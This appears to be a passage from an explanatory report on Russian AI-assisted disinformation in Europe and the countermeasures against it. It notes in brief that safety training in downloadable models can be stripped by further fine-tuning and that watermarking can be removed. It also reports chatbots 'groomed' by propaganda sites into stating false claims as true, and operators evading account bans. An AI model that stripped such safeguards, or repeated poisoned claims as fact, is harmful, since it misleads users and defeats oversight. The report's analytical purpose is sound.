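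*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) used a story closer to a Russian smear, in which a witness accuses someone else. In two experiments with 1,250 British participants each, an AI-generated woman said she had seen a fictional politician, Christian Whittaker, drive away from a crash that had injured someone. Warning viewers that the clip had been flagged as a deepfake lowered their belief in his guilt, but they were still more inclined to think him guilty than people who had only read about the crash. The warning explained roughly 13 per cent of the variation in viewers' judgements in the first experiment and 6 per cent in the second.

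In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voice-over that described the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The voice-over and the warning together only halved the video's effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a gap in their account of an event. If the politician was not driving, people still want to know who was, and the false accusation is the only answer they have.

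In the first experiment, participants believed the witness more when her synthetic voice had an Indian accent than when it had a British one. Spearing and colleagues had expected the opposite. They thought Britons might notice the flaws of an artificial voice more easily in a familiar accent. If so, an AI narrator speaking English might sound more natural to a German than to a Briton, but nobody has tested this with Matryoshka's clips.

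### How far the experiments apply

The experiments probably overstate the effect of a typical clip on social media. Participants were paid to watch, and Clark and Lewandowsky excluded those who could not answer a simple question about the video. Someone scrolling through X can stop watching after two seconds. Participants also knew nothing else about Carter or Whittaker, whereas voters already have opinions about a mayor or a chancellor. Participants answered within minutes of watching, so the results do not show what they would have believed on election day. Someone who thinks a politician is guilty may also still vote for that politician's party.

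Other differences work in the opposite direction. The warnings appeared on their own before the video, while a label on a platform is easy to miss. Most counterfeit clips carry a trusted outlet's logo, which might make them more convincing than an unknown podcast. People are also more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, a tendency psychologists call the illusory truth effect. According to *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, generative AI could make such repetition more effective by rewording the same message for many accounts.

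The little-known candidates in Germany's state elections most resemble the fictional politicians in the laboratory studies, so a smear against them could work on someone who watches it closely. The studies did not measure how many people would watch that closely, and the reach data suggest that few do. Much of the writing about deepfakes is not based on measurements. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, found a lot of speculation about the harm they could do.

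### When politicians call real recordings fake

Fakes can also cause harm by giving people a reason to doubt what is real. The "liar's dividend" is the benefit a politician gets from dismissing a true story or a genuine recording as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation.

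Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that when people had read about the scandal, the false denial reduced opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, to between 32 and 34 per cent. It worked better than staying silent or apologising. When people had seen the scandal on video, the denial made no significant difference in most cases. The denial did not reduce general trust in the media.

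Real videos may become easier to discredit. Schiff and colleagues finished their experiments by the end of 2023, before most people could make realistic videos, and thought false claims of deepfakes might work better as awareness of the technology grew. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a false deepfake warning on the real video lowered the average rating of guilt from 2.18 to 1.29. The drop in their third experiment was smaller and could be due to chance. In both experiments, the warning seemed to come from a neutral party, which people may trust more than a politician with something to hide.

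A Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, tried this defence in July 2023, claiming that AI had generated a recording in which he and others expressed embarrassing views about the 2018 revolution. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026). Reactions to his statement showed less trust and more uncertainty than reactions to an actual deepfake, so he does not seem to have convinced many people.

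Warnings can add to the doubt. The general warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment made people less willing to rely on the video, though no more likely to think it was fake. They recommend avoiding such warnings. A government that keeps telling citizens that any video might be a Russian fake could therefore make them doubt real videos as well. These experiments cannot show whether fake clips themselves reduce trust in Euronews or the BBC. To find that out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and know which of them had seen the clips.

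### Russian stories in chatbots' answers

False stories can also reach people through chatbots. The best-known attempt involves the Pravda network, a large group of websites that pose as local news portals in dozens of countries and republish translated material from Russian state media. PISM, the Polish institute, explains that this volume of text gets into the data developers use to train language models, so a model may treat a frequently repeated claim as true. Researchers call this "grooming" the model. A chatbot that searches the web can also find the sites while answering.

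Estimates of how often this works vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots eight times each, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. About 70 per cent of answers repeated contested or false claims in a 2026 test reported in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for the risk of disinformation.

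Much of the difference comes from the questions. GDI asked only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media largely ignore, which researchers call data voids. Alyukov and colleagues also included widely debunked claims, and found that chatbots cited the Pravda network almost only when a question was narrow and obscure. They concluded that a lack of reliable information explained the errors better than successful grooming did. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers in which the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation.

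A model can also repeat a claim without endorsing it. In GDI's test, Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 per cent of all its answers about contested or false claims. For Mistral Large, the figures were 48 per cent and about 34 per cent. Mistral was asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to an unqualified yes.

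Other studies looked at the sources chatbots cite. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports that ISD put 300 questions to four chatbots in five languages, and that nearly one in five answers about the war referred to Russian state-controlled outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots give users access to Russian state media that are under EU sanctions. A chatbot that names such an outlet may be quoting it as an authority or warning against it.

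All of this concerns text, and the Pravda network is separate from Matryoshka and Storm-1516. But an invented scandal is almost by definition a data void, because serious newspapers don't report events that never happened. If the only articles about it are on Storm-1516's fake news sites, a chatbot that searches the web may find no other source. This weakens the case for ignoring false stories, because a published correction gives the chatbot a reliable source to find.

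### Does alarm help the operators?

Sceptics argue that warnings about Russian operations bring the operations attention they could not get by themselves. RUSI's *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?*, a 2025 commentary by Antonio Giustozzi, argues that Western media unwittingly help Russia by portraying its operations as hugely effective. Giustozzi thought this added to Russia's reputation as a major power in information warfare but did little to help it achieve specific goals. Alyukov and colleagues cite research that found moral panic about disinformation lowers trust in the media and increases support for repressive policies.

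This criticism applies more to a headline about Russia destabilizing Europe than to an article that reports a clip's real audience. Fact-checkers and platforms also need someone to describe an operation before they can respond to it.

People who take the threat more seriously point out that small effects can matter when a party falls fewer than 10,000 votes short of entering parliament, as the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance did in Germany in 2025. Voters anywhere in Germany can affect a national election, so *e* in the formula for voters reached rises to 1 if all the German viewers can vote. A clip with 100,000 displayed views then reaches 1,000 voters on the cautious assumptions and 32,000 on the generous ones. If one in 100 of them changed their vote in the party's favour, each clip would bring it 10 or 320 votes. Gaining 10,000 votes would take 1,000 such clips on the cautious assumptions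 and about 31 on the generous ones, if no two clips reached the same voters.

Matryoshka could easily put out 31 clips, so nobody can rule out an effect of that size. But the estimate assumes that every clip reaches 100,000 views, most of them genuine, and that every change of mind favours the same party. The German posts drew little engagement, which makes the cautious figures more believable.

Harm to individuals can be seen without such a calculation. Eric Stehr won his seat in Saxony-Anhalt despite the false murder stories, but he had told Weber that he felt powerless against the fakes, and he planned to file a criminal complaint. Other people may decide not to stand for office if they expect the same treatment. That would be a loss to democracy, but it would not show up in election results, so researchers would have to ask people who never became candidates.

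A third argument is that trust erodes too slowly for studies of a single election to detect. This is plausible, but no short-term result can count against it. People lose trust in governments and news outlets for many reasons, including real scandals and domestic politicians who attack the press. Without long-term surveys, the argument is a reason to do more research but not evidence that the videos have eroded trust.

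### Romania's annulled election

Suspected interference in Romania led to far more disruption than any of the counterfeit videos is known to have caused. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who opposed aid to Ukraine, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election after campaigning largely on TikTok. On 4 December the president released intelligence documents describing coordinated accounts and paid influencers that promoted Georgescu. Two days later, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

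The documents compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere but contained no public proof that Moscow had organised it. It is even less clear how many votes the campaign won. In the RUSI commentary, Giustozzi calls allegations that Russian operations decisively influenced the election "more questionable" than other claims about Russia's capabilities. Romania is also a poor test of the effects of counterfeit news, because the main complaint was about the hidden promotion of a real candidate.

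The strongest defence of the court is that judges can reasonably consider a contest unfair when a candidate has broken the rules, even if nobody can measure the advantage. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending, and the judges pointed to undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI. If courts needed proof that interference changed the vote, it could rarely have legal consequences, because such proof is almost always impossible to get.

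However, the court also set aside the votes of more than two million people who had chosen Georgescu, and the authorities later barred him from the new election. Many of his supporters saw this as proof that the system was against them. JD Vance, the American vice-president, used the annulment in a speech in Munich in February 2025 to argue that European leaders were afraid of their own voters. Russian operations had spread stories about stolen elections for years, and now they could cite a real election that a court had cancelled.

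Romania repeated the election in May 2025, and Nicușor Dan, the pro-EU mayor of Bucharest, won. The country got a newly elected president about five months later than planned. The TikTok campaign helped cause a constitutional crisis whether or not Russia ran it. If Russia did run it, it failed to install its preferred candidate.

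## What governments, platforms and AI companies do about it

Romania's court intervened after people had voted. Most other countermeasures come earlier, while someone is making, spreading or paying for a video, or before the public has seen it.

### Banning the operators' accounts

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, so they sometimes discover an operation before its material reaches the public. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation whose accounts the company had banned. The Russians ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local researchers, who apparently did honest work and did not know who was behind it. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage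 Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that some of the falsehoods spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

OpenAI put the Russian operation in category five of the six-category Breakout Scale, where category one means material stayed in a single community on a single platform. OpenAI had never before disrupted an operation at that level. But ChatGPT probably contributed little to that reach. In most of the activity OpenAI saw, the operators were writing reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian operations "closely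 resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

The main benefit of the ban was information. According to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, the reports gave details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The reports warrant the same caution as the Social Design Agency's reports to its client.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users supplied material to Russian state media. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who turned Moldovan and Romanian news into Russian-language articles and amplified fabricated claims about President Sandu before the 2025 election. Another user, who worked for a state outlet, had Claude write screen captions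 and voice-over scripts for broadcast. In one of the state-media cases, when Claude marked claims as unverified, the user told it to present everything as confirmed.

Anthropic also banned a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a radio station. It linked this person to Politology, a remnant of the Wagner group's influence business. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, reportedly took control of Politology in late 2023. OpenAI saw signs that the same organisation was behind the fake research centre in Latin America. These cases give some support to the Ukrainian directorate's claim that Russian services use generative AI, although neither operation made videos for Europeans.

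| Announced | Company | Who used the model | What for | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | "Stop News", apparently run by a marketing company | Propaganda content | Africa, Britain |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Promoters of the "International Burke Institute" | Publicity, Telegram material, channel logos | Germany, France, Poland and others |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions, scripts | Moldova, Latin America, Africa |
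| September 2026 | Anthropic | A radio coordinator | Broadcasts, contracts, forged documents | Central African Republic |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | The "Social Research Center" | Internal reports, forged documents | Latin America |

None of these operations is Matryoshka or Storm-1516. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the one closest to the Ukrainian accusation, which promoted the Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. According to Bitdefender, the operators also supported German-language Telegram activity that attacked Ukraine, the EU and Germany's government. Typical posts got few views, though some channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

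Banned operators often come back. OpenAI exposed Stop News in October 2024 and caught it again a year later. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that by then the operation was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. In a case from Bangladesh, Anthropic found one person rotating through 29 Claude accounts. The Latin American operators got past OpenAI's ban on users in Russia and its account checks by connecting through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

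A ban also leaves the operator's audience intact. Accounts tied to Rybar, a Russian network with an established following, used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that, according to OpenAI, the impact of such campaigns depended more on the accounts' reach and coordination than on AI content.

### Models that anyone can download

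Account bans work only when the model runs on the company's own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its output. Anyone can download the weights and run the model at home or on a rented server. The developer then cannot see the prompts, close an account or recall the copies.

The developer's other safeguards are also easy to remove. Someone who has a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests by training it a little further on examples in which it complies. If separate software adds a watermark to each video, the user can delete that step from the program.

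The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent have released video generators that users can download and run themselves, and a small version of Alibaba's runs on a good gaming computer. Free voice-cloning models need even less computing power. Vlahčević Lisinski (2026), in *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, warns that Russia is using Chinese AI to spread lies about the war. An account ban by an AI company in San Francisco will not stop an operator in Moscow who runs a suitable model on their own computer.

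Bans still have some value. The best commercial models are easier to use than the free ones and often make more convincing videos, so operators who lose access work more slowly and produce worse ones. Operators who keep using the commercial models leave evidence that investigators would never get from a model run on a private computer.

### Watermarks and the duty to label deepfakes

Viewers could ignore a fake video more easily if it were marked as AI-generated. A visible logo like Sora's is easy to cover up, but an invisible watermark is harder to remove.

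A simple version raises the brightness of some pixels slightly and lowers that of others, following a secret pattern that looks random. The detector multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by +1 or −1 according to the pattern, then adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative numbers nearly cancel out. If there are *n* pixels, the mark changes each by *a*, and their brightness normally varies with a standard deviation of *σ*, the marked picture's total stands out by about

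*z* = *a*√*n* / *σ*

standard deviations, assuming the pixels vary independently. For a million pixels, a change of 1 and a standard deviation of 50, *z* is 20, which would practically never happen by chance. If somebody crops the picture to a hundredth of its size, *z* falls to 2, and about one unmarked picture in 44 would score as high. Modern systems use neural networks and survive more editing, but compression, cropping and filming the screen all weaken the signal.

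Cameras and editing programs can attach a provenance record to a file, which is a cryptographically signed statement of where the file came from and how it was changed. Changing the file or the statement afterwards makes the signature invalid. However, the record is easy to remove, and many platforms have discarded such data when users upload a video, so viewers can't tell from a missing record whether a video is real.

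Provenance could be more useful against counterfeit news if the real broadcasters used it. If Euronews signed everything it published and X displayed the signature, a clip with the Euronews logo and no signature would look suspicious whether or not AI had made it. That would require outlets and platforms to cooperate, and viewers to notice when a signature was missing.

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form, and people or organisations that use the generators to make deepfakes must disclose this to viewers, as PubAffairs Bruxelles explains in *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, according to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*. That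 extension ended thirteen days after the Ukrainian directorate's statement. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that companies that break the marking rule now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

It is too early to say what the duty has achieved. National market surveillance authorities will enforce it, with non-binding guidance from the European Commission, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

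The EU AI Act's duty to disclose AI-generated content will do little against covert operations, because their operators use stolen logos to make videos look real, and a label would defeat that purpose. The act covers AI output used in the EU even if the user is elsewhere, so a contractor in Moscow may well be breaking it, but German market regulators cannot collect a fine there.

The duty on makers of AI generators to mark their output is more promising because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. Someone who makes a fake with an ordinary commercial tool may leave a mark in it without knowing, and a platform that checks for such marks can label the clip itself. This doesn't work for videos made with downloaded models whose watermarking has been removed, or for the many counterfeit videos made with ordinary editing software.

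Labeling also has drawbacks. If honest makers label their AI videos and dishonest ones don't, viewers may come to treat a missing label as a sign that a video is real. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* notes that the rules bind people who had no wish to deceive anyone. The act softens the labeling duty for obvious satire and art, but European comedians still have more reason to worry about it than Russian propagandists do.

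### Taking the clips down

Weber found that Bluesky and TikTok often removed the German fakes quickly, whereas X told one candidate that it saw no reason to remove a video. All three companies operate under the EU's Digital Services Act, but its strictest rules apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X and TikTok exceed that threshold, while Bluesky had only about 40 million registered accounts worldwide in late 2025. Bluesky was more helpful than X despite facing lighter rules, which suggests that a company's own policy mattered more than its legal duties.

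Very large platforms must assess each year how their services could harm elections and public debate, take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

The act does not outlaw false statements or specify which ones a platform must delete. Other EU and national laws determine what is illegal, so two clips from the same campaign can differ in legal status. In Germany, for example, falsely accusing a named candidate of murder can be a crime, while calling for the country's division is usually lawful, even if the caller is a contractor in Moscow. If a clip carries a broadcaster's logo, the broadcaster may also be able to complain about misuse of its trade mark.

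When a candidate reports an illegal video, the platform must issue a decision and explain how to challenge it. The candidate can then complain to the platform again, go to an independent dispute body whose decisions are not binding, or seek a court order, but the election may be over before any of these produces a result.

Official enforcement is slower still. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and issued the act's first fine, €120 million, two years later. It fined X for selling blue ticks that could make viewers think X had verified an account's owner, for keeping a poor advertising archive and for obstructing researchers. These failings make influence operations harder to trace, but the decision did not settle whether X had done enough about disinformation, which the Commission was also investigating. The Commission opened another case in December 2024, against TikTok,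 over the Romanian election. A two-year investigation can improve a platform's preparations for later elections, but it is too slow to help candidates during a campaign like Germany's in 2026, which lasted about three months.

Deleting a video, even quickly, does limited damage to a network with disposable accounts, because it can post the same file again in minutes. Platforms can compute a digital fingerprint of each deleted clip and block matching uploads, but changing the clip's border or speed may prevent a match. Removing all the accounts that spread the clips together disrupts the operators more, because they have to buy or build replacements.

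Protection is also uneven across platforms and countries. Vlahčević Lisinski argues that Telegram, American platforms outside the reach of EU law and the candidate countries of the Western Balkans are especially vulnerable, according to a summary by the Ukrainian site iPress, which published a translation of the commentary. Telegram matters because most of Matryoshka's early material appeared there before it reached X. A platform's own rules can also fail. Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU in October 2025, but Storm-1516's false story about conscription reached Hungarians through Facebook advertisements the following spring.

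### Sanctions, ambassadors and criminal complaints

Western governments have also sanctioned the people and organisations behind the operations. EU sanctions freeze any assets they have in the EU, forbid Europeans to provide them with money, and bar the individuals from entering. Britain's own sanctions list includes the Social Design Agency and, since December 2025, Rybar and the Dugin think tank linked to Storm-1516.

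The operations have continued despite sanctions. The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency in July 2023, but eleven months later it was still receiving assignments, including one to discredit the Paris Olympics. The EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan in December 2025, and Storm-1516 went on to target Hungary, Armenia and the Baltic states in 2026. A contractor who lives in Russia and is paid in roubles by the Russian state can keep working without access to EU banks.

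Sanctions probably deter the contractors' suppliers more than the contractors themselves. European companies provided part of Doppelgänger's web hosting, and any that knowingly serve a sanctioned customer now risk prosecution, as do paid influencers and advertising agencies in Europe. The operators can use intermediaries or hosts outside Europe, but both cost money and make the operation less reliable. Nobody has published figures showing how much.

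Diplomatic protest has had no visible effect. Germany summoned the Russian ambassador in December 2025, and Matryoshka began its largest known German campaign six months later. The protest might have prevented something worse, but there is no way to tell. A summons does put the accusation on record in front of allies, who can then support joint sanctions. Germany asked its EU partners for new sanctions in September 2026.

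A criminal complaint, such as the one Eric Stehr planned over the false murder stories, is unlikely to bring anyone in Moscow before a German judge. It may still be worthwhile, because prosecutors can require companies to hand over account data and may find an accomplice they can prosecute. The complaint also gives the victim an official record that the accusation is false.

### Fact-checking and early warnings

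The remaining approach is to make people harder to fool. Vlahčević Lisinski argues that regulation alone is not enough, and that Hungary's 2026 election showed the value of independent media, fact-checking, media literacy and persuasive democratic communication. Government-friendly owners controlled much of Hungary's press, but a few independent newsrooms identified Matryoshka's videos early and explained where they came from.

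It is unclear whether the fact-checks affected the election result. Most of the disinformation in the campaign was Hungarian, the Russian clips had small audiences, and many voters had their own reasons to want a change of government after 16 years. Péter Magyar might have won just as easily if nobody had debunked the Russian videos. A better test would compare voters who read the fact-checks with similar voters who did not. The argument for independent media doesn't depend on such a test, because they are just as useful against falsehoods from a country's own politicians.

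Governments can warn the public before a false story spreads. The Ukrainian directorate's statement was such a warning, as was the British intelligence chief's speech about Putin's "cognitive war", which UNN's *Глава MI6 призвала готовиться к тяжёлым временам и предупредила о «когнитивной войне»* (2026) reported. How useful such warnings are depends on how much detail they give.

| Detail | What people can do with it | What the directorate gave, in the press accounts |
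|---|---|---|
| The false story | Recognise it when they see it | One clear example, the calls to divide Germany |
| The outlet imitated | Check its official site | No names |
| Accounts and web addresses | Remove them, or check who runs them | None |
| Size of the audience | Decide whether a public reply is worthwhile | No figures |
| Who is behind it, and how certain this is | Consider sanctions | "Russian services", with no level of confidence |

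A warning that doesn't describe specific false stories can make people less accurate at telling real videos from fakes. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 political videos that circulate before an election are fake. If a general warning that videos may be fake leads viewers to reject a fifth of what they see, they reject 2 fakes and 198 real videos. If the warning describes the ten false stories, viewers can reject those and keep trusting the rest. The figures are invented, but they fit the effect of general warnings in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments.

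The directorate described the German campaign two months after the last of the September elections, too late to help voters there. Its statement came ten days before Spain's election, for which Matryoshka was preparing or already spreading fakes, but the press accounts of the statement do not mention Spain. A sentence about false El País reports would have been more useful to Spaniards than the general reference to Central Europe.

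Agencies can give such detail without exposing their sources or giving a false story much extra publicity. For example, Anthropic's report on a French advertising agency's network listed a sample of the roughly 70 fake news sites and the X accounts that promoted them, so that other companies could look for the rest. Agencies can also send the links privately to platforms and researchers, and tell the public only what the story claims, whose logo it carries and what is true.

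### Who decides what is false?

Critics object that these measures give governments and companies a say in what people may believe. A government under attack has an interest in calling its critics' arguments Russian disinformation, and some of those arguments will be right. Prices have risen, eastern Germans own less than western ones, and a voter may reasonably oppose sending weapons to Ukraine. If officials treat such opinions as signs of foreign influence, people who hold them honestly will feel unwelcome in public debate. The American government made a similar objection in December 2025, when it barred five people from entering the United States and accused them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

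Large fines can also give platforms a reason to delete any video they are unsure about, because they may pay millions for leaving up an illegal video but nothing for deleting a legal one.

Defenders of the act reply that it does not require the Commission to rule on individual posts, and that it gives users a right to an explanation and an appeal when a platform removes something. That answers part of the objection, but users whose posts are removed shortly before an election have the same problem as the smeared candidate, because a successful appeal may come too late.

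The reply is stronger for counterfeit news. A platform can remove a fake Euronews report because Euronews did not make it, without deciding whether its argument is right. Anyone who thinks reunification was a mistake can still say so under their own name. The rule helps audiences know who is speaking, and it applies equally to a forged report that favours Ukraine. An exception for obvious parody is easy to justify, since nobody mistakes the speaker.

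This reply does not cover an AI-generated sketch about a Ukrainian refugee who gets top marks. The sketch may be spiteful propaganda, but it does not forge anyone's logo, and a German could have made it as political satire. The reply also doesn't help with Doppelgänger's posts from accounts posing as ordinary residents, since requiring everyone to prove their identity would expose whistleblowers and Russian dissidents who write anonymously. Platforms can instead look for suspicious behaviour, such as one person controlling hundreds of accounts, though the evidence for that is often uncertain.

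Company bans raise a similar problem. To find an influence operation, OpenAI and Anthropic have to examine what their users write, and most of those users have done nothing wrong. Anthropic also banned people for helping to write news that RT and Sputnik published openly, which some would regard as ordinary journalism for a government they dislike. Anthropic says the users fabricated claims and passed stories through several outlets to make them look independently confirmed. That is a good reason in those cases, but the public has only the company's account. Banned users also usually have to appeal to the company that banned them, whereas courts review government sanctions.
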